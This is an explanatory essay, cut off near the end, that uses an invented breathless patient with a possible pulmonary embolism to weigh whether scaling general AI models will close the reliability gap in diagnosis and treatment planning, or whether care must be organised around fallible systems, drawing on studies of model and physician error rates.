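# Diagnosis and treatment planning with AI: better general models, or new ways of working with imperfect ones?

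## What diagnosis and treatment planning ask of an AI system

Diagnosis means finding the illness that explains a patient's symptoms. Treatment planning, which researchers also call management reasoning, means choosing tests, drugs, procedures, referrals and follow-up, and revising those choices as the patient's condition changes. Since chatbots such as ChatGPT became widely available in late 2022, many doctors have asked large language models (AI systems that produce text in reply to text) about both. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025), a study of the harm that AI advice could do to patients, reports that 66% of American physicians use such models.

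AI models now outscore doctors on many written tests of diagnosis, but they still make errors that could seriously harm a patient. Specialists disagree over whether better models will remove those errors or whether hospitals and clinics have to change how they work.

### One patient, four tasks

Mrs Keller, an invented patient, is 72 and has chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a lasting narrowing of the airways. Two weeks after a hip operation, she arrives at an emergency department short of breath, with a sharp pain whenever she breathes in.

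Somebody first has to gather the facts. A nurse measures the patient's pulse and oxygen level. Her left calf has been sore for three days, but she doesn't mention it because she thinks the operation caused it. She has also stopped taking the blood-thinning tablets her surgeon prescribed, because they upset her stomach. A doctor who asks about her medicines and presses on the calf will learn both things. A language model depends on someone else to ask unless it interviews her itself, and even then it cannot press on her calf. Researchers mostly test models on written patient cases, called vignettes, which usually include details like the sore calf. Wu and colleagues point out that the people who prepare such cases often edit them for clarity and completeness.

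The next task is to rank the possible diagnoses. Causes of sudden breathlessness range from a tension pneumothorax, in which air trapped in the chest compresses the lungs and heart, to lack of fitness. *Imaging in patients with acute dyspnea* lists the most common emergency diagnoses as pneumonia (about 25%), heart failure (18%), a flare-up of COPD (15%) and asthma (10%). Mrs Keller's history makes a COPD flare-up the obvious candidate, but her operation, her calf and the abandoned tablets point instead to a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot that has travelled to the lungs. The ranking also depends on severity, because an embolism can kill within hours and may deserve attention before a more likely but milder illness.

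The next step is testing. An electrocardiogram and a blood test can reveal a heart attack, a chest X-ray can show pneumonia, and a CT scan with injected dye can show the clot. A D-dimer blood test helps to rule out clots in many patients, but a recent operation raises the result even without a clot, so a high value would mean little for Mrs Keller. Ordering every test would create other problems. Lin, Burke and colleagues (2025), in *Potential Diagnostic Error for Emergency Conditions, Mortality, and Healthy Days at Home*, list the harms of overtesting as pain, anxiety, allergic reactions, and further tests to follow up findings that turn out not to matter.

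Suppose the scan shows a clot. Her doctors now have to choose a treatment and keep revising it. They will probably prescribe an anticoagulant, a drug that stops clots from growing, but the choice and dose depend on her kidneys, her wound could bleed, and she has already stopped taking one such drug. If her blood count falls the next morning, the plan has to change. *Enhancing therapeutic reasoning* contrasts treatment with diagnosis in a similar way: what the patient wants doesn't affect which illness she has, but it can properly determine how doctors treat her, and treatment needs monitoring and frequent adjustment. *Management reasoning scripts* also includes the allocation of limited resources, such as the last free bed in intensive care, in its definition of management reasoning.

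Treatment planning is harder to grade than diagnosis. An examiner can check a diagnosis against an answer key, but *Types of therapeutic errors in the management of osteoporosis* notes that it is sometimes very difficult to call a treatment decision "correct" or "best".

In practice the four tasks overlap. *Incidence, contributing factors, and predictors of diagnostic errors in medical inpatients* (Marx, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026) describes a real patient with a history of extensive vein clots, whose doctors paused an anticoagulant before a bowel procedure. Three days later the patient had a sharp pain on breathing in, and their oxygen level dropped. The doctors suspected pneumonia, saw no sign of it on the X-ray, and decided to watch and wait. Later that day the patient fainted, and a CT scan showed clots in both lungs. The decisive facts had been in the record throughout, but the doctors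 gave them too little weight, so they considered embolism late and therefore ordered the scan late.

### General-purpose models and scaling

A general-purpose model is a large AI model that a developer trains on broad data for many uses, not specifically for medicine. The models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are examples. The developer repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers to make it better at predicting the next piece of a text, then trains it further to give useful answers. The model picks up medical knowledge along with everything else in the data.

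A specialised clinical tool is an AI product for clinicians, usually a language model that answers from retrieved medical sources. When a doctor types a question, the software searches guidelines and journals and gives the model the relevant passages to answer from. Such a product may run on a general-purpose model, so specialised tools and general models are not cleanly separate.

Scaling means improving a model through more training data and computation, more computation at answer time, or both. Scaling training means building a larger model or training it for longer on more text, which benefits every user of the new model. Scaling at answer time leaves the model unchanged but uses more computation on each question. The model may write out a long chain of intermediate reasoning before answering, or produce several answers and compare them. For Mrs Keller, more training might help a model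 connect hip surgery with embolism, and more computation at answer time might lead it to check for embolism before settling on COPD. Neither would give the model information about her calf if nobody asked her about it.

### Reliability and average accuracy

Two systems could each give the right answer in 95 of 100 emergency cases but make very different mistakes. One might make five trivial errors, such as scheduling a follow-up appointment a week later than necessary, while the other misses five heart attacks. If only five of the hundred patients had heart attacks, the second system would have missed every one and still been 95% accurate.

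Reliability is how consistently a system avoids serious errors across cases and wordings, as distinct from its average score. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) draws on aviation, nuclear power and car-making to divide reliability into four parts: whether a system gives the same result when someone repeats the task (consistency), whether it copes with rewording and other small changes (robustness), whether its confidence indicates when it will fail (predictability), and how much damage its failures do (safety). The paper is about AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with software tools, but the four parts also apply to medicine.

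Their consistency measure also distinguishes between systems with the same average accuracy. For each task, they take the share of repeated runs that succeed, *p*, compute (2*p* − 1)², and average the result over all tasks. Suppose one system always succeeds on 95 of 100 cases and always fails on the other five, while another has a 95% chance of success on every case in every run. Both have an accuracy of 95%, but the first scores 1 and the second scores (0.9)², or 0.81. A hospital can identify the kinds of case the first system fails on and avoid using it for them, but the second system could fail on any patient.

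To score safety, Rabanser and colleagues multiply the probability of a violation by its average severity, weighted from 0.25 for low to 1 for high, and subtract the product from 1. If each wrong answer counts as a violation, the system with trivial errors scores 1 − 0.05 × 0.25, or 0.9875, and the system that misses heart attacks scores 0.95. The scores differ by only 0.0375, although the second system's errors are far more dangerous to patients. For this reason, the researchers keep safety out of their overall average and treat any worsening in it as a separate constraint. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) describes the same pattern in agents generally, with most failures benign and some catastrophic.

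The reliability gap is the difference between how reliable a system is and how reliable it would need to be for doctors to act on its answers without checking them. The size of the gap depends on the task, since more error is acceptable in a reminder about a flu vaccination than in a decision to send Mrs Keller home.

Medical errors can also be divided into omissions and commissions. An error of omission is a failure to recommend something the patient needs, as when a plan for Mrs Keller lists inhalers and steroids but not a scan. An error of commission is a recommendation that is inappropriate for the patient, such as a full dose of anticoagulant while her wound is bleeding. To count both, Wu and colleagues had specialists rate thousands of possible actions by how far the benefit outweighed the harm. They could then measure the share of needed actions that a system recommended, which falls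 with omissions, and the share of its recommendations that were appropriate, which falls with commissions. Both measures gave severe errors more weight. A system that recommends nothing makes no errors of commission, so the researchers included "do nothing" as a comparison to measure the harm of inaction.

A hospital can respond to a reliability gap by keeping a human in the loop, which means a person reviews each output before it takes effect. It can instead keep a human on the loop, which means a person monitors and audits the system without reviewing every output. It can also use a deferral rule, under which the system passes some cases to a doctor and handles the rest.

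Deferral requires a signal of which cases are risky, and a natural one is the system's own confidence. A system is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. For deferral, its confidence must also be lower when its answer is wrong. A system that is right in 95 of 100 cases and reports 95% confidence in every one is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help identify the five errors.

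Human review is itself vulnerable to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer when one's own judgment or the evidence gives good reason to reject it. Wu and colleagues note that high accuracy can make this bias worse. A doctor who reviews the answers of a system with 95% accuracy sees, on average, nineteen correct answers for every wrong one, and may stop checking carefully.

### How often doctors misdiagnose

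Doctors make these errors too. The US National Academies define a diagnostic error as a failure to establish an accurate and timely explanation of the patient's problem or to communicate it to the patient (Mahajan, 2024, *From diagnostic errors to diagnostic excellence in emergency care*). The best recent estimate is that such errors affect about one in ten patients who, like Mrs Keller, are assessed in an emergency department and then admitted to a medical ward.

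In *Diagnostic Discrepancies Between Emergency Department Assessment and Internal Medicine Discharge Diagnosis*, Ackfeld, Guechi and colleagues (2026) followed 515 patients at a Swiss hospital. They compared each patient's emergency diagnosis with the one on discharge from the ward, or on day 28 for patients still there. One investigator classified the clear cases with a fixed decision procedure, and senior physicians judged the 134 uncertain ones. The diagnoses differed in 52 patients (10.1%). Half of these cases were wrong diagnoses, and half were missed or delayed ones. The team did not count a difference against the emergency doctors if nobody could reasonably have identified the illness at that stage.

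The study rightly calls the result a discrepancy rather than an error, since the ward's diagnosis may itself be mistaken. Another weakness is that the sample covers only 515 of 3,971 admissions, because patients had to consent and doctors had to complete a questionnaire. Nobody knows whether the remaining patients fared better or worse.

Estimates of how often diagnosis goes wrong vary with the method used. Marx and colleagues had two internists review the records of 347 medical inpatients at five Swiss hospitals for missed opportunities to make a correct and timely diagnosis. They found at least one in 52 patients (15%), 43 of whom were harmed. Failure or delay in considering the correct diagnosis contributed to 40 of the 52 cases, and failure or delay in ordering necessary tests contributed to 31. Such judgments are subjective. Working independently, the two reviewers both saw an error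 in only 18 patients, and they settled the disputed cases by discussion.

Lin and colleagues found a much lower rate in American insurance claims. Among 302,837 hospital admissions of people aged 65 and over for ten emergencies, including heart attack, stroke and pulmonary embolism, they looked for patients whom an emergency department had sent home in the previous nine days. After subtracting the visits that would have happened anyway, they estimated potential diagnostic errors at 3.2% overall, 4.0% for pulmonary embolism and 15.6% for spinal abscess. This method misses patients who were admitted under the wrong diagnosis or died at home. Axios' *Patients are hurt by diagnostic errors more often than you think* (2024) reports a rate of 23% at 29 American academic hospitals, but only among patients who had died or gone to intensive care, who are more likely to have been misdiagnosed.

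Breathless patients appear to be harder to diagnose and treat than most. *A novel interpretable deep learning model for diagnosis* cites earlier studies in which the emergency diagnosis matched the discharge summary for 54–88% of patients with acute heart failure and 47–67% of those with pneumonia. Among older breathless patients, emergency doctors gave the correct treatment in 64% of heart failure cases, 54% of COPD flare-ups and 68% of pneumonias.

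An AI system's error rate should be compared with doctors' own, because a patient who doesn't get the system's answer gets a doctor's, which may also be wrong. Perfection is the wrong standard even for doctors. Lin and colleagues argue that pursuing perfect accuracy causes harm through overtesting, and they cite earlier work that treated a miss rate below 2% as acceptable for heart attack and embolism. But the Swiss doctors' 10% error rate isn't directly comparable with a model's score on vignettes, because the doctors had to find the facts themselves, under time pressure, and the researchers judged them against what emerged later on the ward. The 10% is also an average that, like a model's score, combines trivial and dangerous errors.

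### Three meanings of "solved"

People who say that AI has solved diagnosis, or soon will, can mean different things. Often they mean that a model scores above the average doctor. In *The Future of AI-Facilitated Medicine*, Topol (2026) quotes a stronger forecast from the AI executive Mustafa Suleyman, who expects models "better than the vast majority of expert clinicians in any discipline at diagnosis" within a couple of years. This forecast still only compares models with doctors, and it does not cover treatment.

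A stronger claim is that a system's output is safe to act on without review, meaning that the reliability gap has closed for that task. Rare, dangerous errors matter most for this claim, and small tests reveal little about them. If a system handles 100 cases without a serious error, its true rate of serious error could still be as high as about 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. To show a rate below one in 1,000 with the same confidence, testers would need roughly 3,000 representative cases without a serious error.

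"Solved" can also mean that patients do better, with fewer deaths, less lasting disability or more healthy days at home. Establishing that requires comparing patients treated with and without the system. A safe and accurate system might change nothing for Mrs Keller if her doctors would have found the clot anyway, or if nobody is there to run the scanner at night. A system that is unsafe on its own could still improve her chances if it prompts her doctors to consider an embolism and they catch its mistakes.

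Proponents of better general models think scaling will make dangerous errors so rare that the reliability gap closes. Others expect serious errors to persist for the foreseeable future. They would organise care around imperfect systems, because they think patients' safety depends on how doctors and machines divide and check the work. A third group would let the machine do certain well-defined tasks alone. They argue that having a doctor check every answer in those tasks adds delay or new mistakes without enough benefit, and that deferral and a human on the loop can protect patients there.

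## The case that better general models will close the gap

The boldest forecasts come from the companies that build the models. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, wrote in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025), "We will see the arrival of medical superintelligence in the next few years." He means expert-level performance across all of diagnosis, along with strong planning and prediction in working clinics, so his forecast covers treatment too.

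Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, gives a longer timeline. He predicts that in 10 to 15 years "medicine won't look like it does today", because AI will personalise treatments and cure major diseases (Fortune, 2026). In a Wired interview quoted in the article *Google DeepMind CEO*, he said he could imagine AI helping with diagnosis "or even having an AI kind of doctor", but he excluded nursing.

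Karan Singhal, OpenAI's head of health AI, said in an early 2026 interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Universal Medical Intelligence*, that current models perform "incredibly well for most people, most of the time". According to HIStalk's *Healthcare AI News 7/23/25* (2025), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called ChatGPT "a better diagnostician than most doctors in the world" but said he would not want to entrust his own medical fate to it without a human doctor involved.

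Physicians who share the optimism usually make more modest claims. David Reich, chief clinical officer of the Mount Sinai Health System in New York, called one OpenAI model "quite accurate, possibly ready for prime time" in Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors*. Reich, who had no part in the study he was commenting on, also asked how hospitals could introduce such a model in ways that improve care. Topol, a cardiologist, expects AI to make diagnosis much more accurate but considers language models unready for broad medical use today.

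Hardly anyone on this list says that hospitals will soon be able to act on a model's answers without checking them. Suleyman expects performance indistinguishable from a human's within a few years but thinks doctors should keep the central role, according to SMARTmania's *AI Microsoftu porazila lékaře, jenže skutečného pacienta ještě neviděla* and a Czech report from October 2026. His colleague Dominic King told Fortune (2025) that "doctors aren't going anywhere". The claim that scaling will close the reliability gap therefore goes further than most of these statements. It rests on four arguments from companies with products to sell.

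### Rising scores

Scores on medical tests have gone up with each generation of models. Singhal's main evidence is HealthBench, a test that OpenAI published in May 2025. It has 5,000 realistic health conversations and about 49,000 criteria for judging the replies, such as whether the model states a crucial fact or tells the user to see a doctor. More than 250 physicians wrote the criteria, and a language model grades the replies. On the hardest part, HealthBench Hard, GPT-4o scored zero when the test came out. By early 2026 OpenAI's best models had reached about 40%, and Singhal put competitors' models in the 20s.

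That rise probably overstates the progress. OpenAI filled HealthBench Hard with the conversations that existing models had handled worst. Some of those poor answers will have been bad luck, and the same model would have done better on a second attempt, so scores on such a set tend to rise even without a better model. OpenAI also wrote the test it uses to measure its own products.

Another of Singhal's results measures reliability more directly. His team asks a model the same question up to *N* times and keeps only the worst score, which they call worst-of-*N*. A model that gives a good answer nineteen times in twenty and a dangerous one the twentieth time has an excellent average but a terrible worst-of-20 score. Singhal says that the worst performance of o3, a model from 2025, was far better than the best performance of GPT-4o, from 2024. If that holds up, newer models are more consistent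 as well as better on average, which this side of the debate needs to show. However, the score combines many criteria, including tone and clarity, so a reply can do well on most of them while omitting the information the patient most needed.

More computation at answer time also helps, with diminishing returns. Singhal suggests that a user with a hard question could ask a model ten times and have it combine the answers. He also says the smallest GPT-5 models now do about as well as o3 did on health questions, at much lower cost.

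Independent researchers have found a similar trend. *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026) compared two generations of OpenAI models on 70 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The older model, GPT-4, included the exact diagnosis or a very close one in its list of possible diagnoses in 72.9% of cases, and o1-preview, released in 2024, did so in 88.6%. The newer model did better on 17 cases, worse on five and the same on the other 48.

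### The bitter lesson

Many AI researchers cite *The Bitter Lesson*, a short 2019 essay by the computer scientist Richard Sutton, as a reason to expect scores to keep rising. The essay describes a recurring pattern in the history of AI. Researchers build their own knowledge of a subject into a program, which improves for a while and then plateaus. Eventually a rival method overtakes it by relying on search and learning, which get better as computation gets cheaper. Sutton's examples include chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. The lesson is bitter because the losing programs contained experts' hard-won insight.

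Brodeur and colleagues trace the history of diagnostic software from the 1950s through early statistical systems, programs that followed hand-written rules, and symptom checkers. Language models now consistently outperform these older programs on difficult published cases, although nobody designed the first of them for diagnosis. On this view, even if a hospital spends years encoding rules for chest pain, the next general-purpose model will handle it better. If the argument is right, general models will also overtake specialised clinical tools.

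The lesson may not carry over so neatly to medicine, because scaling works best where feedback is plentiful and clear. A chess program can play millions of games and gets a clear result at the end of each one. A doctor who sends a patient home may never learn what happened next, and many treatment decisions have no single correct answer to learn from.

OpenAI's own practice also doesn't fully follow the theory. The company works with about 260 physicians who compare answers, look for dangerous ones and help turn their judgments into tests and training data. Singhal says that every major stage of training now benefits from this health work. A defender of Sutton can reply that the model is still learning, because the doctors give it examples rather than rules to follow. Even so, the improvement in medical scores is partly due to medical expertise, not only to larger models and more computation.

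Suleyman departs from the lesson more openly. He expects medical superintelligence to be a system focused on medicine, partly because he thinks a narrower system is easier to control. In *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*, King and Nori (2025) present Microsoft's experimental MAI-DxO as a step in that direction. MAI-DxO gives a general-purpose model a set of hand-designed roles, much like those of doctors on a panel.

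### A fallible doctor as the standard

Optimists say that even if the models never become perfect, they only have to do better than doctors. Topol cites an estimate from Johns Hopkins researchers that diagnostic errors kill or permanently disable nearly 800,000 Americans a year. If doctors miss four embolisms in every hundred and a model would miss two, then relying on doctors instead of the model leaves two more patients in every hundred undiagnosed.

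The comparison favours the model even more where people have no doctor to consult. Singhal's first goal is to make medical expertise available to everyone, and OpenAI says that over 230 million people a week already ask ChatGPT about health and wellness. Brodeur and colleagues argue that wider use of AI in hospitals might reduce the harm that error, delay and lack of access already cause, although people often regard AI advice as the risky option.

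This is a good argument against demanding a flawless machine, but a model that is more accurate than doctors on average could still make more of the dangerous errors. Doctors also have different blind spots, so a colleague on the next shift may catch what the first one missed. If thousands of hospitals rely on one model, the same blind spot affects patients in all of them.

### Supplying the missing information

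Fourth, Singhal thinks text-based performance is already good outside subspecialties, and that a large part of the remaining problem is getting the right context to the model. He calls this "less of a model issue and more of a product issue".

His interviewer, Nathan Labenz, gave several leading models his son's test results for about a month while the boy was in hospital with cancer, and compared their advice with the oncologist's. The models and the oncologist disagreed perhaps half a dozen times, mostly over minor matters such as whether to give electrolytes that day. In hindsight, he thought the doctors had been right in about two out of three disagreements, nearly always because they could see the boy's colour and how he was breathing. This is one father's impression, not a study, but it suggests that the models lacked information rather than reasoned badly.

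Developers are trying to supply that information. In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which lets users connect medical records, wellness apps and wearable devices to the chatbot (Goldman, 2026, *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Health in a push to become a hub*). OpenAI gives the example of a patient worried about a laboratory result. The answer depends on why the doctor ordered the test, earlier results, and the patient's illnesses and medicines. Doctors often lack complete information too. In *ChatGPT Health and what AI can do for a broken system*, OpenAI's Fidji Simo, who has seen more than 20 specialists for one condition, notes that only 16% of physicians fully exchanged and integrated electronic patient information as of 2021.

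Images are harder, and Singhal describes two ways to handle them. A model can use software tools to find and examine the important slices of a scan, much as a radiologist scrolls through it, or developers can convert the scan into a form that the model processes directly alongside text. He expects a mixture of the two, and concedes that models still have significant room to improve on images and voice. Models have improved faster at asking questions. ChatGPT once almost never asked a follow-up question about a health problem and now often does, and research systems such as MAI-DxO and Google's AMIE gather information before making a diagnosis.

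For Mrs Keller, a connected record would give the model her hip operation and her prescription for blood thinners, but not the fact that she had stopped taking them. Good follow-up questions might bring out that fact and the sore calf, though someone would still have to examine the leg. Adam Rodman, an internist at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, thinks this kind of work limits present systems. In an interview with Narang (2026), in *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?*, he said that models are very good at using information a physician has selected, or at collecting it from a patient in conversation. He said they are "not at all good" at the rest of the diagnostic process, which includes examining the patient, hearing hesitation in a voice and telephoning other people.

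### Six experiments with one family of models

Rodman is also one of the senior researchers behind the study by Brodeur and colleagues, the strongest single piece of evidence for the optimists. The team posted a first version in December 2024 under the title *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, and *Science* published the final version in April 2026 without the word "superhuman". Five of the six experiments tested o1-preview on written cases, and the sixth tested the full o1 model on real emergency patients. The physicians' scores for most of the written cases came from earlier studies that used the same material.

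The researchers gave o1-preview 143 difficult cases published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, and two physicians graded its lists of possible diagnoses. The lists included the correct diagnosis in 78.3% of cases and ranked it first in 52%. On a subset of 101 cases, the model did better than a physician baseline. It might have seen some of the published answers in training, so the researchers compared cases from before and after its training data ended. Accuracy was 79.8% on the earlier cases and 73.5% on the later ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When asked which test to order next in 136 of the cases, the model chose correctly in 87.5% and made an unhelpful choice in 1.5%.

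Two physicians graded write-ups of 20 teaching cases on a ten-point scale for how well each explained its reasoning. The model earned full marks on 78 of 80 write-ups, senior doctors on 28 of 80, and doctors in training on 16 of 72.

The treatment-planning test used five cases based on real patients. The task was to decide what to do next, and 25 experts had agreed in advance how to award points. The median score was 89% for o1-preview, 42% for GPT-4, and 34% for physicians using conventional resources. After statistical adjustment for the particular cases and doctors, o1-preview scored 48 percentage points higher than the physicians (95% confidence interval, 38 to 59).

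This is the most striking result in the paper, but it rests on only five cases. The model answered each case three times, so its score comes from fifteen responses. The 89% is the share of available points the answers earned, not the share of patients who would have received the right treatment. The total also doesn't show whether the model lost points on trivial items or vital ones.

**Unreleased diagnostic cases.** The test used six cases that researchers have kept private for decades, so no model could have memorised them. The model's median score was 97%, against 74% for physicians with conventional resources, but with so few cases the difference was just short of statistical significance. GPT-4 had already scored 92%.

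**Estimating probabilities.** For five primary care cases, the model estimated how likely a disease was before and after a test result. An earlier study had given the same cases to 553 clinicians. The model was only modestly better than GPT-4 overall, but it was clearly better than both GPT-4 and the clinicians at interpreting the result of a test for reduced blood flow to the heart. The clinicians' estimates varied much more than either model's.

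The sixth experiment used the records of 76 randomly selected emergency patients at Beth Israel Deaconess. For each patient, o1, the older model GPT-4o and two senior internists proposed up to five diagnoses at three moments: on arrival (triage), after an emergency doctor's first assessment, and on admission to a ward or intensive care. They had only the text in the record at that moment. Two other senior physicians graded the lists without knowing who or what had written them. When the researchers asked them to guess, one answered "can't tell" 84% of the time and the other 94%, so the blinding worked.

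| Exact or very close diagnosis on the list | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| On arrival (triage) | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| After the emergency doctor's assessment | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| On admission | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

The model's lead was largest at triage, when staff have the least information and must act fastest. Michigan Public describes one patient, similar to Mrs Keller, who had a pulmonary embolism and improved before getting worse. The doctors suspected the medicine had stopped working. The model picked out a history of lupus, an immune disease that can inflame the heart, and correctly suggested it as the cause.

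The same table shows that o1 was far from ready to work unchecked. At triage, none of its five suggestions was close to the right diagnosis for 25 of the 76 patients. By admission that number had fallen to 14, but it was only 16 for the better of the two physicians, and the differences at that stage were not statistically significant. The graders agreed on the exact score for only 54% of the lists.

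### What a newer model would and wouldn't change

The study tested the model only on text, whereas doctors also use images, sounds and the patient's appearance. Its emergency patients came from one hospital. All the cases were retrospective, so the model's answers could not affect anyone's care. Brodeur and colleagues add that emergency doctors often care less about naming the disease than about deciding who needs treatment first and who can go home. Rodman told Michigan Public that the model would probably have done worse on the records of somebody who had spent a month in hospital.

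Optimists can also answer the concern that the model tested, o1, is old. OpenAI has replaced it several times since 2024, and the researchers expect newer models to do at least as well. Similarly, Microsoft says it reproduced MAI-DxO's results after moving from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. SMARTmania points out that even Microsoft's study left out the latest models, such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Published research in this field nearly always describes systems at least a generation out of date, so it probably understates what current models can do on the same written tasks.

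But a stronger model doesn't remove the other limitations. Even if it scored 100% on the 76 records, nobody would know whether it would have helped those patients. Brodeur and colleagues therefore call for prospective trials, which enrol patients before anyone knows their outcomes and then follow them. They also want health systems that adopt such tools to monitor safety, efficiency and cost as well as diagnostic accuracy. Rodman told Narang that the results don't mean "just deploying it makes a difference in patient care", and his co-author Arjun Manrai told Michigan Public that no one on the team thinks the findings justify replacing doctors.

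### Averages and rare severe errors

Scaling will close the reliability gap only if it reduces rare, severe errors as well as raising average accuracy. It could well do so, because medical textbooks cover heart attacks and embolisms extensively, which gives models plenty to learn from. But average accuracy can also rise while dangerous errors remain. For example, a model might give 150 wrong answers on 1,000 emergency patients, ten of them dangerous. If its successor gives 80 wrong answers, including the same ten, accuracy rises from 85% to 92% without making the patients most at risk any safer.

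Small studies can't distinguish these possibilities. Showing that severe errors are rare takes thousands of cases, and showing that they have become rarer takes even more. To have an 80% chance of showing that a new model had cut severe errors from one in 200 cases to one in 400, researchers would need roughly 9,400 cases per model if they tested the two models on separate groups of patients. They would need fewer if they gave both models the same cases or chose cases in which a severe error is likely, but the second method wouldn't measure how often such errors occur in ordinary practice.

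Brodeur and colleagues took one direct measurement of this kind. For 18 of the teaching-case responses, they measured the share of "cannot-miss" diagnoses, those that could be disastrous to overlook, that appeared on the model's list at triage. The median for o1-preview was 92%, but in about a quarter of its responses the share was 62% or lower. Its results were not significantly better than those of GPT-4, the senior doctors or the doctors in training, though the sample is too small to rule out a real improvement. Still, on the same set of cases, o1-preview had far outscored all three on the quality of its written reasoning.

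## The case that care must be organised around systems that err

Some of the researchers behind the optimists' best evidence don't share the optimists' conclusion. Peter Brodeur and Adam Rodman, who worked on the six experiments with o1-preview and o1, also led *The State of Clinical AI*, a review of the most influential studies of 2025, with Ethan Goh and Jonathan Chen of Stanford. *Clinical AI Has Boomed* (Handler, 2026) reports that the review found the most consistent benefits where AI supported clinicians, and concluded that newer models alone were unlikely to drive the next phase.

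A meeting convened by the medical journal *JAMA* reached a similar view. *AI, Health, and Health Care Today and Tomorrow*, the account of the meeting by Angus, Khera and colleagues that the journal published in October 2025, treats the model as only one part of what a hospital introduces. Other parts include the screen on which doctors see the model's output and the training they receive, and a poor screen or no training can considerably reduce the benefit of a good model. The setting also matters, because an alert for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, may work differently in an emergency department than on a ward. Habli, Sujan and Lawton (2024) propose asking whether the use of an AI is safe instead of whether the AI is safe.

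These researchers accept that models are improving, but they think hospitals should still arrange the work so that somebody catches a wrong answer before it harms a patient.

### Capability and reliability

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, made the general argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025. They describe a "capability-reliability gap", in which systems become able to do a task long before they do it dependably. Their term compares what a system can do with how dependably it does it, whereas the reliability gap compares a system with what a task requires.

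Their main example contrasts chess with driving. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself, and losing a game harmed no one. Self-driving cars also improve by practising, collecting data and practising again, but a mistake on a public road can injure someone. Developers therefore had to expand each round of practice cautiously, and the process took more than two decades. Medicine is like driving because a hospital cannot let a model try thousands of treatments on patients to see which fail.

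The same example gives the optimists some support. Topol, in *The Paradox of Medical AI Implementation*, writes that the self-driving car company Waymo started in 2009 and, after more than 15 years of work, now has over 90% fewer serious accidents than human drivers. So the gap can close, at least for a task where failures such as crashes are obvious to everyone.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept Sutton's bitter lesson as an observation about AI methods but say it has never held for products. Social media companies' recommendation systems use increasingly general learning methods, yet programmers still write on the order of a million lines of code around them. A hospital would similarly need software that fetches the right records, and rules about who must respond to a warning.

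In 2026 they measured the gap with Stephan Rabanser and others, testing 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on 165 general assistant tasks and 26 airline customer-service tasks. Each model attempted every task five times. They also reworded the instructions, introduced software faults, changed the format of the data, and asked the models to rate their own confidence. Accuracy rose substantially over the 24 months, but the combined score for consistency, robustness and predictability rose only a little, improving moderately on the airline tasks and hardly at all on the general ones. Models often failed a task they had solved on another attempt, and larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones.

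Newer models did state their confidence more accurately and break fewer rules, and models that reason before answering were generally more reliable than those that don't. But on the general tasks, the newest models were no better than earlier ones at giving wrong answers lower confidence than right ones, which a deferral rule would need. None of the tasks was medical, and the team used a single software setup for each set of tasks. The study is good evidence that accuracy and reliability can improve at different speeds, but it doesn't measure how reliable clinical models are.

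Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan, in *New Paper*, a post about the study, list three ways they could be wrong. Their measures involve some subjective choices. Accuracy might also become so high that nobody minds if the few remaining errors are unpredictable. Finally, reliability may be improving slowly only in comparison with accuracy. If the current trend continued linearly, agents would be fully reliable in three years.

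They don't expect reliability to rise in a straight line, because they think each tenfold cut in unreliability will be about as hard as the one before. If each cut took three years, for example, moving from 90% to 99.999% would take twelve. They think high-stakes autonomous work needs 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy before reliability stops being a concern, and they doubt that agents built on language models are on track to reach it. This is a forecast, and no medical data support either curve. The 10% discrepancy rate at the Swiss hospital suggests that doctors don't meet that standard of accuracy themselves.

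### Facts that nobody recorded

Other arguments that AI systems will keep making mistakes come from medicine itself. One is that a model can't use information it hasn't been given. An emergency medicine trainee interviewed for *Resident Physicians’ Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Implications for Medical Education* said that doctors have to look at the patient, "because our numbers don't say everything".

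Hospitals also depend on unwritten knowledge, such as which surgeon answers the phone at night. Narayanan and Kapoor make this point about organisations in general in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay. They add that privacy concerns can keep organisations from sharing data with AI companies, so a model may have to learn separately in each organisation.

Better follow-up questions would weaken this argument, but somebody would still have to examine Mrs Keller's leg. A doctor who reads only the notes has the same problem, so whoever is at the bedside has the advantage.

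Some uncertainty would remain even if a doctor had every available fact. Toma and Yusupov (2026), in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, imagine software that reads chest X-rays, flagging 95% of patients who have pneumonia and correctly clearing 90% of those who don't. If 100 of 1,000 patients have the disease, the software flags 95 of them and 90 of the 900 without it, so only 51% of its positive results are right. A doctor can't tell from a positive result alone whether a particular patient has pneumonia.

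Toma and Yusupov conclude that clinical judgment must bridge the gap between statistics and the individual. This follows only if the doctor knows something the software doesn't, such as how the patient's cough has changed since yesterday. Otherwise, the doctor faces the same odds as the software. Better models could improve those odds, but when two illnesses look identical at an early stage, neither a model nor a doctor can reliably tell them apart.

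### Choices that depend on the patient

Mrs Keller stopped taking her blood thinner because it upset her stomach. She might accept some discomfort to lower her risk of another clot, or she might prefer an injected drug. Two patients with the same scan can reasonably choose different treatments.

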